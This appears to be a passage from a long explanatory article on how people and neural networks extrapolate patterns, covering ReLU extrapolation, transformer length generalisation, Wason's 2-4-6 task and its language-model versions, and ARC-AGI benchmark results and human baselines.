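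However, a preference for straight lines can't be the whole explanation. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students only falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. The correct continuation five steps later is 3. A straight line through the last two numbers would drop below zero at the next step, but the students' typical error was to predict too slow a fall. They were also much more accurate than people had been with rising series. The typical student took account of more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter gave correct predictions.

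Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that falling series are easier because the observed numbers already cover most of the distance to the answer and zero sets a limit. In a rising series, the correct answer may be far larger than any number the person has seen.

### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks also continue a curve in a straight line, for a reason that is easier to pin down. Their basic unit, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 if it isn't:

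ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The graph of a ReLU is two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network makes curves by adding many such pieces together. For example, four units are enough for a rough copy of x² between 0 and 2:

f(x) = 0.5 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.5)

The network's output equals x² at x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and is linear between those points. Its last kink is at x = 1.5, so the slope is 3.5 from there on. At x = 10 the network gives 32, although 10² is 100.

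More units would make the copy smoother, but they wouldn't solve the problem. A network that has learned x² almost perfectly between −2 and 2 has a slope of about 4 at the right-hand edge. If it continues with that slope, its answer at x = 10 is

4 + 4 × (10 − 2) = 36

The error is still small at x = 3, where the network gives 8 instead of 9, but at x = 100 the network gives 396 instead of 10,000.

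Any network of this kind has a limited number of kinks, so its output must eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. Beyond that range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their networks' predictions along any direction away from zero. They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks. Far from the data, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from zero.

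Moving a kink around outside the range of the training data doesn't change the training error, so nothing guides where gradient descent puts kinks there. This makes the straight continuation less surprising, though it doesn't replace the proof.

The students who learned the inverted U made roughly the error that this result predicts for a ReLU network. A straight line continuing the curve's slope at the edge of the training range gives 77 at x = 100, and the students answered 81. People may still use a different mechanism, since EXAM produces a similar line from a few remembered examples.

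### Periodic functions

A network that continues in a straight line does especially badly on waves. Suppose it has learned sin x from 0 to 2π, one complete wave. The slope at 2π is 1, so five units further on the network predicts about 5, while the sine never rises above 1. If the training range had ended at the top of a wave, the network would predict a flat line at 1, which is right only at the peaks.

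Training a network on more waves extends the range it has learned, but it still fails to continue the pattern beyond that range. The network can reproduce ten waves without representing that they repeat. Xu and colleagues found such failures with cosines, quadratic functions and square roots.

ReLU networks can extend a straight line correctly only if the training data vary in enough directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, the networks made much larger errors once that input changed. The copying network trained without any examples of a 1 in the last position failed for a similar reason.

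### Building part of the rule into the network

Replacing the ReLU with a unit shaped like the function being learned can improve extrapolation. Xu and colleagues found that networks built from cosine units could extend cosines, and networks built from squaring units could extend quadratic functions. But squaring units worked in a network with two layers and not in one with four, because squaring the result of a squaring unit gives x⁴ and higher powers. Cosine units were hard to train when there were many inputs.

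Another way is to change what goes into the network. If the network receives x² as an input, it only has to learn a straight line with slope 1. At x = 10 this input is 100, and continuing the line gives the right answer. The new input adds no information beyond what is in x, but it turns a curve into a line, as a logarithmic scale does for people looking at exponential growth.

Xu and colleagues used this method to predict how objects move under gravity. Their networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances when given only masses, positions and speeds. They did better when the researchers first calculated the part of the gravity formula that depends on mass and distance and supplied it as an input.

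The structure of the network can do the same job. To find the shortest route to a town, a standard algorithm repeatedly applies this step:

new distance = the smallest value of (distance to a neighbouring town + length of the road from there)

Suppose a town has two neighbours. One is 3 km from the start and has a 4 km road to the town, and the other is 5 km from the start and has a 1 km road. The town's shortest distance from the start is the smaller of 7 and 6 km. A ReLU network can extend the addition to longer roads because addition is linear. Networks extrapolated badly when they had to learn the nonlinear step, choosing the smallest value, from examples. When Xu and colleagues built that step into the network, it gave good answers for larger road maps with new distances.

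All of these repairs require someone to know part of the rule in advance, such as that the data are periodic.

### Longer sums and longer strings

A series can also go beyond the training range by being longer, even if its individual elements are familiar. *Length generalisation* means giving correct answers for inputs longer than any in training, such as when a model trained to add 15-digit numbers correctly adds 20-digit ones.

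Early results with transformers were uneven. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on sums of 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit numbers. But models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain point, more training examples made little difference, so neither model size nor the number of examples was the main problem.

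One cause is how a transformer represents order. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers add a *position encoding*, which marks each token's position. If every position has its own learned marker, training on 15 digits never adjusts the marker for position 16. Markers based on the distance between tokens avoid this problem, but a longer input contains distances that did not occur in training.

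For addition, designers can give the same marker to digits with the same place value, such as the tens digits of both numbers. They can also start the markers at a random number during training, so that training includes high markers even when the sums are short.

The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum also matters. We normally write the leftmost digit first, but in 999 + 1 that digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column. A model that writes the units first needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step, however long the numbers are.

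These repairs are task-specific. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that even with carefully tuned position encodings, transformers do not reliably handle inputs many times longer than those in training.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a restricted programming language can solve the task at every length. Xinting Huang and colleagues later made this precise using a language called C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and compare the counts.

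To check brackets nested at most four deep, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The difference must always be between 0 and 4, and it must be 0 at the end. None of these steps depends on the length of the string. An attention head can supply the counts by averaging over all earlier positions.

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise on tasks with such programs once its training strings are long enough, but they did not say how long the strings must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first numerical bounds on this length, for small transformers. In their account, a model generalises when short inputs can reproduce all of its internal behaviour on long ones. More complex tasks need longer training inputs.

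Yang and colleagues then proved that no procedure can calculate, from a program's size, a training length that guarantees success, even for C-RASP programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof uses the fact that, for any equation in whole numbers, one can write a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different letters solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

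The equation x² = 61y² + 1, where y must be at least 1, is short, but its smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program based on it rejects every string with fewer than about two billion letters, so shorter training strings cannot distinguish it from a program that always rejects. The smallest solution is even larger for some other equations, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution.

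This is another form of underdetermination. With 2, 4, 6, rules with different values of c give different fourth numbers, but here two short programs may agree for as long as anyone could check. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and the programs people want to teach a model are rarely this hard to tell apart.

Real computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. For transformers with such *fixed precision*, Yang and colleagues found that a sufficient training length exists and can be calculated, though in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

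### Longer examples or more examples

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how the length of training examples trades off against their number. One task was to decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of a small alphabet. No string with fewer than 15 letters can contain them all, so the rule "always answer no" fits all shorter examples, however many there are. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of exactly 15 letters contains them all, compared with nearly half of random strings of 45 letters.

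Their theorem turns this into a general bound for transformers with fixed precision. Let s be the number of different letters, K the maximum training length, and C a length that depends on the models involved. The guarantee applies only when K is at least C, and it requires a number of training strings proportional to 1/a, where a is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s.

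With two letters and C = 10, the numbers are:

| Maximum training length K | Chance a | Training strings needed, compared with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.59 | about 1/600 |
| 30 | 0.98 | about 1/1,000 |

Doubling the length of each example from 10 to 20 letters reduces the number of strings by a factor of 600, but adding another ten letters reduces it much less. Lengthening the examples therefore helps a lot up to a point, after which adding more examples helps more.

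Henry and colleagues tested this by training ordinary transformers on three kinds of task, with test strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings often sharply reduced the number of examples the models needed. More complex tasks required longer examples and more of them, but the size of the model being trained made little difference. The theory gives only the general pattern, because its constants are too large to be used to work out how long the training strings for a real model should be. Its basic version also leaves out position encodings.

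*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with what transformers learned. No theory explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. This makes sense because a person can show that a task is easy in theory by choosing suitable weights by hand, but training may never find those weights.

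A theory can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. According to several theories, transformers can't decide whether a string has an even number of 1s because they lack the means to compute it. In experiments, small transformers failed to learn even their training examples, which suggests that the problem was in training.

C-RASP's predictions were wrong in the other direction for tasks in which a model must look up what followed an earlier token, then look up what followed that one, and so on. C-RASP predicts trouble with these tasks. The reason is that its form of attention averages over positions and, unlike the induction heads described earlier, can't search for matching content. Yet Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that solved a task of this kind on longer strings than those in their training data. The team also found that different tasks need different position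 encodings, which current theories don't explain.

### Language models and number series

A language model that continues 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 receives the numbers as tokens, not as points on a scale, so the straight-line result for ReLU networks doesn't predict its answer. The answer also depends on the model's training text, which will have included many series that grow by a constant factor.

Whether the model answers at once or writes out intermediate steps matters a great deal. To predict the number five steps ahead in one go, the model has to find the growth factor and apply it five times within a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model can instead write 403, 1,097, 2,981, 8,103 and 22,026, one multiplication at a time. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can in principle carry out any computation, given enough steps. The theories they tested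 cover only answers given in one go.

Writing out steps can also keep each step within the range of lengths seen in training. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes Sudoku experiments in which a model reasons in segments and summarises its work between them. The total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the segments stayed about equally long. According to the paper, this is much easier than handling a longer input all at once.

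For a growing series, this solves only part of the problem, because the numbers get longer. The thirtieth number in the series above has 14 digits, so the multiplication also requires length generalisation. A model that can run code avoids this by using a program to do the arithmetic.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested large pretrained language models and found that these behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch on one task. They conclude that a theory of language models must take into account their training and data as well as their architecture. The results on short and long strings may therefore not reliably predict how a current model will continue a series.

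A model's arithmetic mistakes would also differ from the error people make with exponential growth. If the model writes 413 instead of 403 at the first step and makes no further mistakes, its fifth number is about 2.5% too high. A slip in the other direction would make it too low. People who underestimate the growth factor repeat that error at every step, so their answers are consistently too low and the gap widens. With a factor of 1.22 instead of 2.72, the fifth number is 55 times too small.

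A fair comparison would also give people and models the same chance to calculate. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to use formal mathematics and gave them 30 seconds for each series. A reasoning model that writes out every multiplication is doing what those students were told not to do. It is better compared with a person using pencil and paper, and the students' quick estimates with a model that has to answer immediately.

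## Testing a guessed rule with new observations

A solver who continues a printed series usually can't test a guessed rule before answering. In Wason's 2, 4, 6 task, where the hidden rule is "increasing numbers", the solver can test a guess on new triples. Most of Wason's students still announced a wrong rule first, even though testing should make the rule easier to find.

### What Wason's students did

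Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. When a student announced a wrong rule, the experimenter said so and the student carried on, for up to 45 minutes. Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong rule was "increasing intervals of two". By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the correct rule.

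Wason counted how many triples agreed with the students' written reasons and how many went against them. If the reason is "going up in twos", then 8, 10, 12 agrees with it and 1, 2, 3 goes against it.

| Average before the first announcement | Right first time (6 students) | Wrong first time (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Triples against the student's reasons, for each one in agreement | 1.79 | 0.24 |
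| Triples tried | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Share of triples that broke the hidden rule | 21% | 4% |

Fifteen of the 22 had not tried a single triple that went against their reasons.

Two of the students began with the same three triples: 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; and 20, 22, 24. One then tried odd numbers (3, 5, 7), smaller steps (1, 2, 3), a falling series (3, 2, 1), doubling (2, 4, 8) and a repeated number (2, 2, 4), and the first rule he announced was correct. The other tried 1, 3, 5 and announced that the rule was to add two each time. After learning that this was wrong, she proposed three versions of almost the same rule: the middle number is the mean of the other two, neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and the same number is added each time. She got only one "no", for 12, 8, 4, and responded by narrowing her rule, although the correct one was broader. She found it after trying 1, 4,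 9.

A guess that is too narrow is proved wrong only when a triple it excludes fits the actual rule. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task doesn't look scientific. He also suggested a milder explanation, that number-series puzzles had taught the students to expect only one rule to fit.

### When positive tests are the better choice

A *positive test* tries a case that one's current hypothesis says will fit the rule, and a negative test tries one that it says won't. Many psychologists saw the preference for positive tests as confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support rather than for mistakes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that a positive test can also prove a hypothesis wrong. Whether it can do so depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true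 rule. For the guess "increasing by two", the possibilities are:

| True rule | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes, because 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes, because 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | No |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes, because 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | Yes, because 4, 6, 2 fits |
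| Increasing by two | Correct | No | No |

A solver can't know in advance which row applies. Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is more likely to expose a wrong guess when the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 40 have it. A positive test checks one of the 100 people picked out. Since 60 of them are healthy, the test has a 60% chance of exposing the mistake. A negative test checks one of the other 9,900 people, of whom 60 have the disease, so it has about a 0.6% chance of exposing the mistake.

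When the guess and the rule each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to refute a wrong guess. Positive tests are therefore more likely to do so whenever the rule covers less than half the cases, as with most diseases and most other things people try to explain. The choice of test also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer may worry more about hiring an incompetent person than about overlooking a good one, and a positive test, which checks people the guess picks out as good, can reveal a bad hire. For a serious infectious disease, missing a case may be worse, and a negative test, which checks people the guess says are healthy, can reveal a missed case.

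Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment in which people did much better without making more negative tests. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED". DAX meant increasing numbers, and MED meant everything else. The participants treated these as two rules to guess and made positive tests of each. A positive test of their guess about MED could also reveal that their guess about DAX was too narrow.

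### Why 2, 4, 6 was misleading

"Increasing numbers" covers only about one triple in six, so positive tests would have been a sensible choice if the students' guesses had been about the right size. They were far too small. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, there are

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700

increasing triples, but only 96 that rise by twos, one for each starting number from 1 to 96. If someone draws an example at random from the triples a rule covers, the probability of drawing 2, 4, 6 is 1/161,700 under the broad rule and 1/96 under the narrow one. By the size principle, this single example favours the narrow rule by

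161,700 / 96 ≈ 1,684 to 1

A student who initially found "increasing numbers" a hundred times more plausible should still have preferred "increasing by two" by about 17 to 1.

Wason broke the assumption that examples are drawn at random by deliberately choosing one that fits many rules more obvious than his own. A helpful setter would also have avoided 2, 4, 6, because a triple such as 5, 17, 60 points to the rule much better.

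The students' own positive tests could not change these odds, because both rules predict "yes" for 8, 10, 12. That answer does rule out some other guesses, such as "numbers which add up to twelve", which one student announced. A "yes" to 1, 2, 3 would have eliminated the narrow rule in one test. About 16% of random triples are increasing, and hardly any of those rise by twos, so a student trying random triples would have refuted the narrow rule after about six attempts on average.

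This defends the students' first guess well, but their decision to stop testing less well. Wason had asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, though also to use as few triples as possible. The defence doesn't cover the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, because after the first they knew that the obvious reading of 2, 4, 6 was wrong. More than half the time, the next triple after a wrong announcement still fitted the rejected rule.

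### The same task for language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting three twice because each ran both with and without written reasoning. Every starting triple fitted four different rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each model played each triple four times, once with each rule hidden, so a model that always made the same first guess for a triple could be right on that guess at most once.

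In each of 45 rounds, the models made a guess and tested a triple. They learned whether the triple fit the hidden rule, but not whether their guess was correct. A game counted as a success if any guess matched the rule. Without special advice, all the models tested more triples that fit their guess than triples that didn't. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. One asked the model to pick a feature of an example and try a triple with the opposite feature. The other used the DAX and MED version of the task. Averaging the published results for each group gives these success rates:

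| Models | Standard prompt | Opposites prompt | DAX and MED prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, therefore applies to the reasoning models and is averaged over the two prompts. The best of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 73% of games without special advice and in 78% with either prompt.

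These improvements support the idea that trying to refute a guess helps, but something else must matter too. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B improved from 33% to 41% even though it ran fewer tests meant to refute its guesses. The tasks differed too much to compare Gemini's 73% with the similar share of students who eventually succeeded (21 out of 29). The rules were different, the students were told when they were wrong, and Gemini could make 45 guesses without penalty.

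The habit can also be trained. Jhaveri and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B model on tests that Qwen3-32B proposed under the opposites prompt. After training, Qwen3-8B's success rate with the standard prompt rose from 21% to 59%.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". The starting words always come from a narrower category than the rule, so the natural first guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task. The player has 20 turns to test other words or announce a rule.

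Twelve models each played 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75%, and 27% of its tests were positive. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Among models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive. Across all twelve models, those that made more positive tests tended to win fewer games. The benchmark consists of games in which negative tests are especially useful, so negative tests may not be the better choice elsewhere.

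When the stronger models failed, they often had strange hypotheses as well. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, for example that they all began with the same letter. Even well-chosen tests won't lead a solver to the right rule if it never thinks of that rule.

All these models are old as of December 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which Jhaveri and colleagues also tested, date from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 is several generations behind. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, gives newer evidence. In one of its games, the player asks whether strings of characters fit a rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning effort and 11 at medium effort. The figures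 don't show how often it used positive tests.

### Games without instructions

In the games of ARC-AGI-3, a player can use any move to test a guess about the rules or the goal, but each move counts against the player's score. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far. Of the benchmark's 135 games, 25 are public. The rest are split equally between a semi-private and a private set, which serve the same purposes as in ARC-AGI-2.

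The ARC Prize Foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. Participants got no instructions and had one attempt of about 20 minutes at each game. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

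This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) had people think aloud as they played, which can reveal wrong guesses that a record of moves would not show.

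### How the score works

The benchmark scores action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs compared with people. For each completed level,

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure is the median for people who completed that level on their first attempt. A system that needs twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Systems can earn a little extra for beating the human figure, but no system can score more than 100% on a game.

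Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. Suppose a system matches the human figure on the first four levels and takes twice as many moves on the last two. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 6) / 21 ≈ 61%

If it completes only the first three levels, matching people on each, it scores 6/21, or about 29%.

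The human figure leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What went wrong in the early runs

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In May, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had also scored under 1%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of error.

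The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to reproduce a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus had seen what both actions did, but it never combined them into a plan.

The models also treated the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on actions that would make sense in those games. The third error resembles the mistake people make in Wason's task. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while following the wrong rule that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to complete anyway. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

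AI coding agents first compared each of these runs with a written solution, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from separate runs because the official ones did not include its reasoning. The analysis helps identify kinds of error, but it can't establish how much each kind lowered the score.

### What the models could remember

Part of the difficulty came from the *harness*, the software that feeds observations to a model and controls what it can remember. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, OpenAI investigated and found two problems with the official harness.

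After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its earlier moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, and many levels take more moves than that.

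OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the oldest material with a summary when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the foundation's official scores come from the harder semi-private games. In the same article, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings as fair if the developer did not design them for the benchmark and everyone can use them.

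By September, the foundation was testing models in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the *provider adapter*, also keeps the private reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
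|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its memory was intact, Astra did almost as well without the extra reasoning. In the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because the harness deletes reasoning outside the visible reply, and a model with reasoning turned off does all its thinking in that reply.

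Memory can't explain the whole rise since March, because Astra scored 62.7% even in the standard harness. The quality of its notes probably helped. Astra kept track of each game in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models use shorthand like this, but less precisely.

Keeping the reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer, since people also remember what they were thinking on the previous move. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the measure counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time without lowering its score, while people had about 20 minutes. The foundation also paid participants for finishing games, not for using fewer moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about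 $342 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a person, before bonuses.

### Writing the game as a program

Some systems improve a model's play by having it write the rules of the game as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early example. Its agent writes a Python model of the game, checks it against past observations and tries to simplify it. The simplification is a practical version of the preference for short descriptions.

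Schema, the system built by Zeng and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen move.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to revise it.
3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal or tests something it is unsure about. This uses no moves in the real game.
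4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness, where it could already keep notes and run code, and 99.2% in Schema. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most moves:

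| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last row measures the harm of ignoring a refutation. In one level, the model assumed it could refuel at the same station more than once. Without the automatic stop, it continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

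A program like this also makes positive tests more informative than in Wason's task. A guess about triples predicts only "yes" or "no", and a guess that is too narrow will get a "yes" for every case it covers. The program predicts the whole screen, so a move the player expects to work can expose a mistake in many ways. But the move still can't reveal a mistake about an object the player hasn't touched.

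The public games are weaker evidence than the hidden ones because they are easier and developers can study them. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. Executable models don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one system that writes its model of the game in Python at 19.8% and another, OPINE-World, at 78.4%.

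Part of the early difficulty may have been reading the screen. *DiG-bench* rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, though it had scored only 0.40% on the semi-private games. But the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may have been easier. The foundation considers perception a minor problem because the Duke harness succeeded with the same screens. However, that harness let the model analyse its past screens with code, which may have helped it interpret them.

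### The scores in November

By November, models from three companies had scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It gives one score per model without identifying the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the result with the provider adapter, so the November scores probably also come from runs in which the models kept their reasoning. If so, they don't show how these models would do in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%.

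Many other models still scored far lower that autumn. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Both had done well on the older grid puzzles.

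## People and machines measured on the same grid puzzles

Chollet designed the first grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to compare people and machines fairly on the same test. An ordinary test doesn't allow a fair comparison because a machine can prepare for it far more thoroughly than a person can.

### Chollet's argument

The argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* has four main premises:

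1. A system can become skilled at a task through knowledge its designers built in or through experience. With enough of either, it can become skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle new ones.
2. A measure of skill alone is therefore not a measure of intelligence. We also have to take account of what the system knew at the start and how much experience it had.
3. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns that knowledge and experience into new skills, over a range of tasks that require it to generalise.
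4. To compare machines with people, a test should assume only knowledge that people have from the start.

Chollet also gives a formula. In outline, each task contributes

skill × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with built-in knowledge worth 10 units. If one needed 90 units of experience and the other needed 990, the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, much like description lengths, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a person or a language model. ARC is a practical substitute. It is designed to keep the total of built-in knowledge and experience small and similar for everyone, by giving each task a new rule, showing only a few examples of it, and assuming little other knowledge.

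ARC assumes nearly innate knowledge that psychologists call *core knowledge*. Ahn and colleagues sorted 75 ARC tasks by the main kind of core knowledge each requires, and put 31 under geometry and pattern, 20 under objects, 15 under counting and 9 under goals.

### Objections to the premises

The early history of the benchmark supports the first premise. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that presented the second version, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC score from any system was still only about 34%. Language models gained many other skills in those years but improved little on these puzzles. But later models, which also learned from vast amounts of data, now solve nearly all the hidden tasks, so some kinds of training must improve performance on new puzzles as well as familiar ones. Chollet's premise allows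 for this, since it says only that skill *can* come without generality. It is a reason to be suspicious of a high score from a heavily trained system, but it doesn't prove that the system lacks generality.

The second premise is hard to check even roughly, because developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data and no one knows how to measure a person's childhood experience in the same units.

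Critics can accept both of these premises and still reject the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. Oddly, the formula also rates an adult as less intelligent than a child if both learn a card game equally well but the adult has played similar games before. That makes sense for a measure of learning, but people also call someone intelligent for what they can do with knowledge they already have.

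The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Even when a puzzle of Chollet's design needs only core knowledge, knowing more can still help a person or machine solve it. The online participants in the study by Ahn and colleagues had an average of 15 years of education, and most adults have seen board games, maps and spreadsheets.

### Three human baselines

LeGris and Vong (2024, *H-ARC*) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each person attempted five tasks, with up to three attempts at each, so roughly 11 people attempted each task. The average score was 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 harder evaluation tasks. On the training tasks, people got 59.9% right on the first attempt and 72.6% within two attempts, the number models now get.

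Other human scores on the same benchmark are much higher than the *H-ARC* average. Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. But they were only two people, and their tasks were different from those in *H-ARC*.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 people in San Diego. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, the team rented computers and tested everyone in person so that the tasks would not leak. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and at least two solved each one in the final benchmark. eWeek gives the panel's average score as 60%.

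| Baseline | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 76.2% (public training), 64.2% (public evaluation) | 60% |
| Two individual testers | 97% and 98% (private) | Not reported |
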